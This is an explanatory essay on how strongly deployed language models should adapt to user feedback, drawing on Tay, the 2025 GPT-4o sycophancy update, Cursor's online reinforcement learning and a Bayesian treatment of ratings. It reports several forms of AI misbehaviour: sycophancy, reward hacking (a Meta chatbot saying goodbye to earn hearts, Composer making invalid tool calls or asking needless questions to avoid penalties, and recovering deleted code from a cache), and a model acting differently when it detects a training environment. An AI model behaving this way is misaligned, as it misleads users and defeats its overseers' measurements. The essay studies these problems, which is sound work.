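# How strongly a deployed AI model should adapt to feedback from a few users

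## How user feedback changes a deployed model

A provider can keep training a language model after releasing it. Users rate the model's answers, correct them, rephrase their requests or give up, and the provider can use any of these reactions, called feedback signals, to change how the model behaves later. These signals are valuable because users try things that no test team thought of, but they can also do damage. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up abuse from the people talking to it, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

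The example used throughout this section is a model with a million users, some of whom ask whether antibiotics will cure a cold. The model answers, "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics do not work on viruses." This answer is correct but rather blunt, and twenty users mark it as bad.

### Where a change can be stored

The lightest kind of change affects the model's replies without altering its parameters. If a user writes "please be gentler," that request becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next reply, which will usually be gentler. The change affects only that user and ends with the conversation. Many assistants also keep a saved memory, a set of notes about the user that the software adds to later conversations. A note such as "prefers a gentle tone on health questions" still affects only that user, but it lasts until someone edits or deletes it.

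A provider can also keep separate parameters for one user, either as a full copy of the model or, at lower cost, as a small add-on loaded for that person. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the replies of a single simulated user, played by another model, who liked concise, casual summaries. After 50 interactions, the adapted model beat the original in more than 85 percent of comparisons. These changes carry over between conversations and, unlike a saved memory, can't be removed by deleting a line of text. The provider can discard the personal parameters, or the user can reverse the changes through further training. When the researchers reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Saved memories and personal parameters are both forms of personalization,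 meaning adaptation that affects only the user whose feedback caused it.

Feedback can also change the shared weights, the parameters that serve every user. Such a change affects even people who have never rated anything, and it lasts until later training alters it or the provider restores an older version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation, as a stopgap. The full return to the previous GPT-4o then took about 24 hours. A rollback also discards any improvements in the update. To remove only the influence of twenty particular ratings, the provider would have to retrain the model without them or approximate the result.

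Shared weights can change slowly or very fast. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. Cursor, a coding-tool company, said it released new versions of its code-suggestion model frequently throughout the day and trained on users' reactions to each one. That model handled over 400 million requests a day.

### What the provider gets to see

Explicit feedback is a rating that someone gives on purpose, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, while implicit feedback is whatever a provider infers from what the user writes or does next. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 had a way to collect feedback, most commonly thumbs buttons.

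A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries very little information. The twenty users may have disliked the tone, disbelieved the fact, or hoped for advice on what does help a cold, and each would produce the same click. They may not even have been rating the answer. When Frik and colleagues tested a feedback tool with 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the text just generated or to the whole feature. Thumbs also measure satisfaction rather than correctness. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Lines* that a user may be frustrated by a correct response they do not understand, or happy with one that is subtly wrong.

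Some services show users two answers side by side and ask which is better. The vote shows which answer the user preferred, but both may be poor. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's comparison site, notes that voters may prefer answers that are longer, more confident or have more emojis, even when the information is no better, and that some may not read both answers.

Users keep or delete a model's edits as part of their normal work, so this kind of feedback is plentiful. Cursor's system learns from which code suggestions programmers accept or reject. But accepting a suggestion shows only that it looked right at the time, and a bug may turn up a week later. A rejection can mean that the suggestion was wrong or that the programmer had changed their mind.

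Follow-up messages are the most detailed kind of user feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that they often contain negative feedback and seldom contain positive feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) put positive feedback at 1.25 percent of user messages and explained that satisfied users often just end the conversation. Some users who have given up do the same, so silence is not a reliable sign of satisfaction. Software can also misread the messages users do send. The automatic sentiment labels that Nam and colleagues used on programmers' messages agreed with human labels 75 percent of the time, and the software had at first often mistaken pasted error messages for anger.

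A provider that uses an AI judge to check whether user complaints improve a model's answers may wrongly conclude that they don't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model revised after seeing the user's complaint with answers it revised without seeing it. The model was more likely to fix the problem when it saw the complaint, yet in most settings an AI judge preferred the answers revised without it.

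### Who gives feedback

Very few people rate a model's replies, at least in ordinary products. Nam and colleagues studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers gave thumbs ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent, and in 2 percent of conversations. Sentiment in their messages gave a signal in about 8 percent of interactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reported that roughly 0.1 percent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction, a heart users can attach to a reply. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) found a higher rate on an earlier Meta chatbot, where 31 percent of users had given a thumb at least once, but that figure covers only people who had agreed to share their data.

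Users who give feedback differ from those who don't. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, found that daily users were more likely to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and that people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample, from May 2023, was not representative. Whether users respond probably depends more on their mood than on their background. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed system where the plain average of ratings implied that 34 percent of answers were satisfactory, compared with 83 percent after correction for who had responded. The 83 percent is an estimate from their own earlier filing. Their simulation is easier to check because the true figure was known. In it, 62 percent of answers were good, but dissatisfied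 users were up to ten times as likely to respond, and the plain average was 26 percent.

Ratings don't always skew negative, though. On Meta's earlier chatbot, thumbs-up slightly outnumbered thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude drew thumbs-up at an above-normal rate when they risked leaving users with distorted beliefs or when users handed personal decisions over to the model. Ratings may also rank tasks fairly well even if they misstate the overall level of quality. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, relied mainly on other measures because of possible selection bias in its thumbs data. Across types of work, however, the share of positive thumbs still correlated above 0.75 with an automatic estimate of how often the model had completed the task.

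If users rate 0.6 percent of answers, as they do at Google, it takes about 3,300 answers to collect twenty ratings. The other 3,280 or so readers may have been content, or annoyed but too busy to rate the answer.

### From ratings to new weights

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward responses that people rated or would rate highly. It starts with a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings to predict how good a response is. Paid annotators have traditionally supplied these ratings, but Han and colleagues used reactions from a chatbot's users. They trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's past responses, 100,000 of which had received a Love reaction, to estimate the chance that a given response would get one. The chatbot then wrote four candidate responses to each prompt, reward models scored them,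 and training made the highest-scoring one more likely.

Feedback from a few users can have a wide effect because the reward model generalizes. If twenty users give a thumbs-down to a curt answer about colds, the reward model may also give lower scores to curt answers about sprained ankles. Training then applies those scores to thousands of new responses, and the scores don't show that they trace back to twenty people.

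Preference tuning trains directly on the ratings, without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) describes an online form of DPO that collects new comparisons during training and makes a small update after each. A related method, KTO, uses single thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, so it suits the kind of data most products collect.

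Kleine Buening and colleagues train a model without ratings. Their method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its answer with and without the user's next message in view. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds "water is wet," and the user objects. The extra words are less probable given the objection, so training makes the model less likely to produce them. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself tell a benign signal from an adversarial one.

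Any of these methods can change the model too much. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it learned from, and heavy training moves the chatbot's responses away from those. Providers therefore commonly keep a copy of the earlier version, called the reference model, and penalize the new model during training when its outputs differ from the reference model's. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The strength of the penalty is usually written β.

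One way of going too far is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. A sycophantic fix for the blunt answer would be to tell people with colds that antibiotics might be worth a try.

### Five settings behind "how strongly"

How large should a change to the model be, given the number of feedback signals, the number of separate people who sent them, and the number of people the change will affect? The size of a change covers five settings, which a provider can raise or lower separately.

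The step size is how far one update moves the model. For a neural network, it depends mainly on the learning rate, which is a multiplier on each adjustment, and on the number of training steps. If a provider trains on the twenty ratings alone, at a high rate and over many passes, the answer about colds will become gentle, but many unrelated answers may also change. If the provider uses a low rate and a single pass, the change might be too small for anyone to notice. If the provider mixes the twenty ratings into a million other examples, they make up 0.002 percent of the data.

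The KL penalty instead limits the model's total distance from the old model. Step size controls how fast training moves the model, while β, the penalty's weight, affects where the model would settle if training ran long enough. Even with a high β, a shift toward "No, I'm afraid antibiotics won't help" incurs little penalty if the old model gave that wording a fairly high probability. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a response is true, so a shift toward the false hedge "antibiotics may help" also incurs little penalty if the old model already gave it some probability.

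A third setting is the weight of user feedback relative to other rewards. Han and colleagues held the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3, and gave the Love score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.1, Love reactions rose by 9.7 percent and the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. At 0.3, Love reactions rose by 28 percent and helpfulness fell by 16 percent. In the cold example, a reward for accuracy would penalize a false answer but not a kind one, so a modest weight on thumbs ratings could soften the wording without changing the fact. That depends on the other rewards keeping their influence. OpenAI believed that its 2025 changes, which included a new reward signal based on thumbs ratings, had together weakened the main signal that was limiting sycophancy.

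If a provider limits feedback to one vote per person, it counts the people who complained rather than their clicks. The limit changes nothing if twenty users each press thumbs-down once. But if one of them asks repeatedly and presses it 181 times, while the other nineteen press it once each, that user accounts for about 90% of the 200 complaints. The limit reduces that share to one vote in twenty. One person may hold several accounts, so the limit works only as well as the provider can tell people apart.

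The last decision is the scope of the change, which depends on which of the three storage places holds it. A note in each complainer's saved memory gives those twenty people gentler wording and changes nothing for the other 999,980. A change to the shared weights gives everyone the gentler wording, including those who liked a short answer and those who will only take in the "no" if it comes first. Tone can differ between users with little harm, but the answer to whether antibiotics cure colds has to be the same for everyone. If the twenty had reported a factual error, the correction would belong in the shared weights, and one verified report would have been enough to justify it.

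## What happened when deployed systems learned from their users

Most of what outsiders know about live products that learn from users comes from the companies that built them. Microsoft and OpenAI explained their systems after public failures, while Cursor described its own when it had improvements to report. None of the three released the underlying data, so their accounts show how such learning can go but are weak evidence of how often it goes well or badly.

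### Tay

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, for Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay was supposed to learn more about language the more people it chatted with, according to Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). But on Tay's website, Microsoft told users that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" and offered each of them a more personalized experience, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. It was therefore unclear from the start whether a user's messages would change Tay for that user or for everyone.

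Microsoft already ran a Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, with 40 million users when it launched Tay. It had also built filters for Tay and put it through stress tests and user studies, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Tay still began posting racist and political abuse within hours of the launch. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, by which time Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to the Wikipedia article *Tay (chatbot)*. That is an average of 100 tweets a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out.

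On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologized. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and said the company had made a critical oversight for that specific attack. PCWorld noted at the time that he did not explain what the vulnerability was. Many people believed, it reported, that when users told Tay to "repeat after me," Tay both repeated the sentence and learned it.

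A program with a repeat command can post whatever a user dictates without learning from it. Tay might also have matched the tone of earlier messages in the same conversation, with no effect on later conversations. Only lasting learning resembles a change to shared weights. It would mean that one user's sentence changed what Tay later wrote to somebody else, for instance because Microsoft's software had added it to a shared store of phrases.

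There is some evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive language from its users. eWeek described Tay as parroting users first and "ultimately generating" offensive conversations of its own. But a bot that copied the tone of whoever was talking to it, or whose original data already contained such language, would look much the same from outside. Employees may also have written some of the tweets. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post suspected that Microsoft's staff had begun to edit Tay's replies during the day, because Tay gave almost identical answers about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign.

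Tay has become a stock example of a machine corrupted by its users. Within days, the BBC's *Tay* attributed the chatbot's views to nurture rather than nature. The case is weaker evidence about learning rates than this suggests. Working out how strongly Tay reacted to each message would require knowing how many people attacked it, how many messages they sent, and how much its replies to uninvolved users changed. Microsoft gave none of these numbers in its apology. Without knowing what went wrong technically, nobody can say whether a smaller step size would have helped or whether the remedy was to remove a command that made Tay repeat users' words.

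The case shows that, within a day, a motivated group can find a weakness that a company's own tests missed. Later developers took this into account. Meta, for example, planned for hostile users when it built its public chatbot BlenderBot 3 in 2022.

### GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them toward impulsive actions. The company traced this partly to ratings that ordinary people had given in good faith.

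OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added the signal based on thumbs ratings and also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores the blunt, correct answer about antibiotics and colds at 0.9 and a flattering, evasive answer at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the correct answer scores 0.78 and the flattering one 0.66. At two fifths, the correct answer scores 0.66 and the flattering one 0.72. The order flips when the thumbs weight passes one third,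 although users' opinions have not changed. Several small adjustments could push a model past such a threshold even if each was harmless alone.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which are automatic tests on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behavior with that of users on the old one. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They had not named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no deployment test for sycophancy. It launched the update despite the testers' concerns, and on May 2 it wrote that this "was the wrong call."

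The New York Times later reported, from interviews with employees, that OpenAI had tried several candidate versions on users (quoted by varunprajan in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*). Users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarizes the same investigation, likewise reports that OpenAI followed the A/B results over this team's judgment. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had already concluded from OpenAI's own account that the company's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the testers' impressions.

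A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Testing more users reduces the error from sampling an unusual group, but this group does not seem to have been unusual. If most people rate a response more highly when it agrees with them, a test on ten million of them will measure that preference more precisely, and the sycophantic model will still pass. The test's measures also included thumbs ratings, which were used to build the new reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

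OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early usage, internal signals and user feedback, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and started the rollback on Monday, April 28. According to the passage that varunprajan quotes, the reaction to the release came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who hated the new version. A fairly small number of complaints therefore revealed a fault that the average rating had hidden. These users could say what was wrong, and staff could check their complaints by reading the model's answers.

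It is still unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment," did not publish the weights of its reward signals, and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. It also said that users' saved memories can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The trouble began before this update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who had been having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The rollback returned everyone to a less sycophantic model, but there is no reason to think that the older model was free of the problem.

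Meta's experiment with Love reactions was a cleaner test, because only the weight on them varied. Han and colleagues gave each of their three versions of the chatbot at least a million prompts from real users. As the weight rose, the chatbot became more cheerful but also said goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" was 0.72 percent with no weight on the reactions, 2.0 percent with a weight of 0.1, and 2.8 percent with a weight of 0.3. Users tended to leave a heart when ending a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes answered gibberish with one farewell after another. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

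This is reward hacking, because the chatbot raised its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The reward model had predicted users' behavior very well. When Han and colleagues compared its scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot with the Love reactions those versions received, the correlation was 0.95. But none of those versions had been trained to earn Love reactions. Once training started to push for them, saying "bye" became an easy way to get more. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down. Filtering the data barely reduced this bias, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

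OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its first proposed remedy was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This makes sense only if long-term satisfaction means something other than continued use. Users came back to HH more often, so a reward for returning would have favored it too. Han and colleagues had chosen Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the product.

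In the second post, OpenAI proposed changes that rely less on users' approval. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as sycophancy even when the A/B results look good, testing for sycophancy before deployment, and giving its testers' impressions more weight.

GPT-4o stayed in use much longer than the faulty update. OpenAI set its retirement for February 13, 2026, when 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it daily. Fortune (2026) put that at perhaps 100,000 people and reported that some were in revolt, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fans had already saved the model from retirement once. Their attachment was real, but it was evidence only about what suited them. OpenAI could respect it for a while by keeping the old model available, without making the new one more like it.

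### Cursor's Tab and Composer

Cursor updates its models far more often than OpenAI did. SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and Bonifacic reported the product's new name in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) on November 30. The experiments described here took place before the name change.

The earlier of the two systems is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. A suggestion that nobody wants is a distraction, so Tab has to judge when to suggest nothing. One solution is a separate filter that estimates the chance of acceptance and hides unlikely suggestions. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself on users' reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if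 the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance earns 0.15 on average, so training favors showing it, while one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. The company sets the threshold by choosing the rewards, and the model learns from users' reactions which suggestions are likely to meet it. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

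The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same amount of coding, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

To keep improving the model this way, Cursor needs fresh reactions after every update. The reason lies in the method, which estimates how a small change in the model's parameters θ would alter its average reward J:

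∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action (making a particular suggestion, or none), R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s. The formula makes rewarded actions more probable and penalized ones less probable. The average E has to be taken over actions that the current model chose. Such data are called on-policy, because the model in training is called the "policy".

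Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version of Tab shows a certain type of suggestion 1,000 times and users accept 200. The total reward is 200 × 0.75 − 800 × 0.25 = −50, so training makes the suggestion rarer. The next version shows it only 300 times, in places where it fits better, and users accept 180. The total is now 135 − 30 = +105, so training should stop discouraging it. But if Cursor kept training on the first 1,000 reactions, which were to the old version, it would keep making the suggestion rarer. This is why Cursor releases new versions so quickly, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to put a version of Tab in front of users and collect the data for the next step.

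In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that does longer programming jobs by reading files, running commands and editing code. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' work with the current version. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites, including one based on its own engineers' coding sessions, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

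Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that large batches are necessary because the objective is noisy even when the data are on-policy. Over enough interactions, most misleading acceptances and rejections cancel out. Fresh data reduce the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it still helps.

In a loop of this size, a few users have very little influence. Cursor did not publish how many users contributed to a cycle, but if a typical exchange took 20,000 tokens, two billion tokens would come from 100,000 exchanges. Twenty dissatisfied programmers with one exchange each would account for 0.02 percent of those exchanges.

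In an A/B test, Cursor compared a version of Composer 1.5 improved this way with the earlier version. The improved model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are small, as expected from a method that takes many small steps. The company gave no sample sizes or margins of error, so outsiders cannot judge how precise the figures are.

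The loop also produced two reward hacks. In one, Composer exploited the way Cursor handled tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things like open a file. Cursor at first threw out examples with invalid tool calls, so an invalid call could never lead to a negative reward. Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

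In the other hack, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. This was harder to spot because good programmers also ask questions when instructions are ambiguous. But the reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking and write the code. The rate of editing would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilize it.

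This second hack makes the A/B figures harder to interpret. If a model avoids difficult edits, a larger share of its remaining edits will survive, so the survival rate can rise while the model becomes less useful. Cursor needed to track the number of edits as well. Doing less was the improvement Cursor wanted in Tab but a fault in Composer, although both were trained in much the same way.

Users may change their habits too. *When Both Sides Adapt*, a paper from November 2026, shows that a model can reward hack by leading users to submit prompts on which it already succeeds. Its scores then rise even if it handles no given prompt better. If programmers learned to keep their hardest problems away from Composer, for example, dissatisfied follow-ups would fall. The paper also identifies the opposite error, in which a test can miss a real improvement because users have not yet discovered what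 the new model can do.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a built-in safeguard. In a simulation, they say, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. But that condition is hard to meet. Programmers eventually find out when code fails to run, which gives them a reason to reject bad work. People who asked GPT-4o for reassurance had no such test, and many liked what they got. Cursor's staff had to investigate to find both of Composer's hacks, and it isn't clear that users' reactions alone would have exposed them.

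Live feedback is only one part of how Cursor trains its models. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning for the next model took place in simulated coding sessions. The model also developed odd habits there, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and the team added rewards to discourage them. Simulation has a weakness that live training avoids. Federico Cassano, who worked on Composer, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes detects whether an environment is fake and behaves differently in training than in production.

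When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it emphasized artificial tasks and short written hints inserted at the point where the model had gone wrong. These tasks also led to cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model was supposed to rewrite a deleted piece of code but instead recovered it from a leftover cache file. Monitoring tools caught this without any help from users, so cheating can be detected in a simulated environment. The announcement did not mention the five-hour loop.

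Other developers can now build such a loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives instructions for an open-source version in which users accept or reject code suggestions, the model updates, and an A/B test determines whether the updated model replaces the old one.

### The goblins of 2026

OpenAI had a different problem with later models, which from GPT-5.1 onward mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. The cause was a reward OpenAI had designed for one optional style. The company's explanation did not involve user ratings, but the incident is relevant to what happens when a provider trains shared weights to please a small group.

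The reward that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality turned out to favor answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company checked, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but came to produce 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the product.

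The remaining third of the goblin mentions appeared in conversations where nobody had asked for a nerdy assistant. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only with them. OpenAI then reused some of the model's outputs as training examples, which passed the habit on. A provider that changes shared weights to give one group of users a different style therefore has to check how the change affected everyone else.

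Feedback from a few people was useful here as a reason to investigate. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started looking into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked OpenAI to include it in the investigation, which found that its use had risen by 175 percent. OpenAI could act on these reports without first turning them into training rewards, and it could count words across its traffic to check whether a few people had noticed a general pattern.

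The habit of mentioning goblins took longer to remove than to find. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it showed the same habit although it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, its coding product, the company had to instruct the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

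### How the cases compare

| | Tay | GPT-4o update | Cursor's Tab and Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Number unknown; Microsoft blamed "a subset" | 500 million a week, after a test on a small number | Number not published; over 400 million Tab requests a day |
| Independence of signals | Low, if the attack was coordinated | Users acted separately but shared a bias | Users mostly acted separately; frequent users probably counted for more |
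| Speed of update | Within hours, if Tay learned at all | One major update every two to three months | 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, about five hours for Composer |
| Reversal | Microsoft shut the account down within 16 hours | New system prompt after three days, then a rollback of about 24 hours | Each new version replaces the last; no rollback described |

Frequent updates allow a bad version to be replaced quickly, but they also leave less time to notice that it is bad. OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring to recognize a fault that affected the whole product. At one release every five hours, Cursor would have released nine or ten versions of Composer in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. Engineers could restore any version they had kept, but they would first have to work out when the fault began. A slow drift, like the fall in Composer's editing rate, might not look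 alarming in any single version.

Restoring old weights also works only while the fault is confined to the weights being replaced. OpenAI could go back to the previous GPT-4o because it still had that model and the bad update was only days old. By contrast, the goblin references were already in the data for the next model.

Limiting each person to one vote would also have helped the three companies to very different degrees. If a few dozen people sent Tay most of its abuse, the limit might have contained the damage, assuming Tay was learning from them. At Cursor, it would shift influence from people who program all day to occasional users, which may or may not be an improvement. It would have done little for GPT-4o, because the bias came from millions of users who each gave an honest opinion, and too many of them preferred to hear that they were right.

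## What statistics says about the size of an update

Feedback should change a model only as far as it changes what the provider has reason to believe, and statistics offers ways to calculate how far that is. In the earlier example of the model's blunt style on health questions, p is the unknown share of all users who would find that style acceptable.

### A prior and some new ratings

The provider starts with an opinion about p, perhaps from tests with paid annotators. Bayesian statistics represents this opinion, called the prior, as a probability distribution over the possible values of p. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which has parameters a and b and a mean of a/(a + b). If the prior is Beta(80, 20), the provider's best guess for p is 0.80. The standard deviation is about 0.04, so the provider is fairly sure that p lies between 0.72 and 0.88.

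The Beta distribution makes updating easy. Its height at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, while the probability of getting u thumbs-up and d thumbs-down from independent users is proportional to pᵘ(1 − p)ᵈ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives another Beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + u, b + d)

The provider updates a Beta(a, b) prior by adding the number of new positive ratings to a and the number of new negative ratings to b. This is why *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* gives a + b as the number of observations the prior is worth. A Beta(80, 20) prior counts for as much as 100 earlier ratings, 80 of them positive.

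Five thumbs-down ratings change the prior to Beta(80, 25) and lower the mean from 0.80 to 80/105, or 0.76. The twenty in the running example would instead lower it to 0.67, and 500 from independent users would lower it to 80/600, or 0.13. In the updated mean, n new ratings have a weight of n/(n + 100), which is about 5 percent for five ratings and 83 percent for 500.

This assumes that every rating comes from a randomly chosen user, which is seldom true. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. At that tenfold difference, 71 percent of ratings would be thumbs-down even if 80 percent of users were content. The chance of five thumbs-down in a row would be almost one in five, compared with about one in 3,000 if all users were equally likely to respond. After five thumbs-down, a provider that knows about the difference in response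 rates should lower its estimate of the share of content users only to about 0.79.

### Five people and five hundred clicks

If the 500 thumbs-down came from five people who each pressed the button 100 times, the provider has learned a lot about those five people but very little about anyone else.

How much the clicks repeat one another depends on the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, define it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Here each cluster is one person's ratings, so

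ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance between people's own long-run averages and σ² is the variance of one person's ratings around that person's average. If people rate at random, ρ is 0. If each person always gives the same rating but people differ from one another, ρ is 1.

Correlation makes an average less precise. The average of m independent ratings, each with variance v, has variance v/m. When every pair of ratings has correlation ρ, the variance grows to v[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m, because each rating also varies together with the m − 1 others. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of ratings by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent ratings that would carry as much information. With 100 ratings per person and a ρ of 0.9,

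design effect = 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1
effective sample size = 500/90.1 ≈ 5.5

Adding 5.5 thumbs-down to the prior gives a mean of 80/105.5, or 0.76. The 500 clicks move the estimate about as far as one click from each of five people would. More clicks from the same five people would barely change the estimate, since their effective sample size can never exceed 5/0.9, or 5.6.

The 0.9 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

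| Correlation within a person | Design effect | Effective sample size | Mean after 500 thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 0.13 |
| 0.0185 | 2.8 | 177 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 24 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 90.1 | 5.5 | 0.76 |

The two middle values come from research on groups of people. Littenberg and MacLean calculated ρ for 112 characteristics of diabetes patients at 73 medical practices and found a median of 0.0185. The highest value, 0.288, was for whether patients had received a kidney test on time, which depends a good deal on how the practice is run. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20. But those figures describe different people who share a clinic or a classroom. One person repeatedly rating the same kind of answer is probably much more consistent, so a value near 0.9 is plausible for repeated clicks on one style, but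 too high for someone who rates a hundred unrelated answers on their merits.

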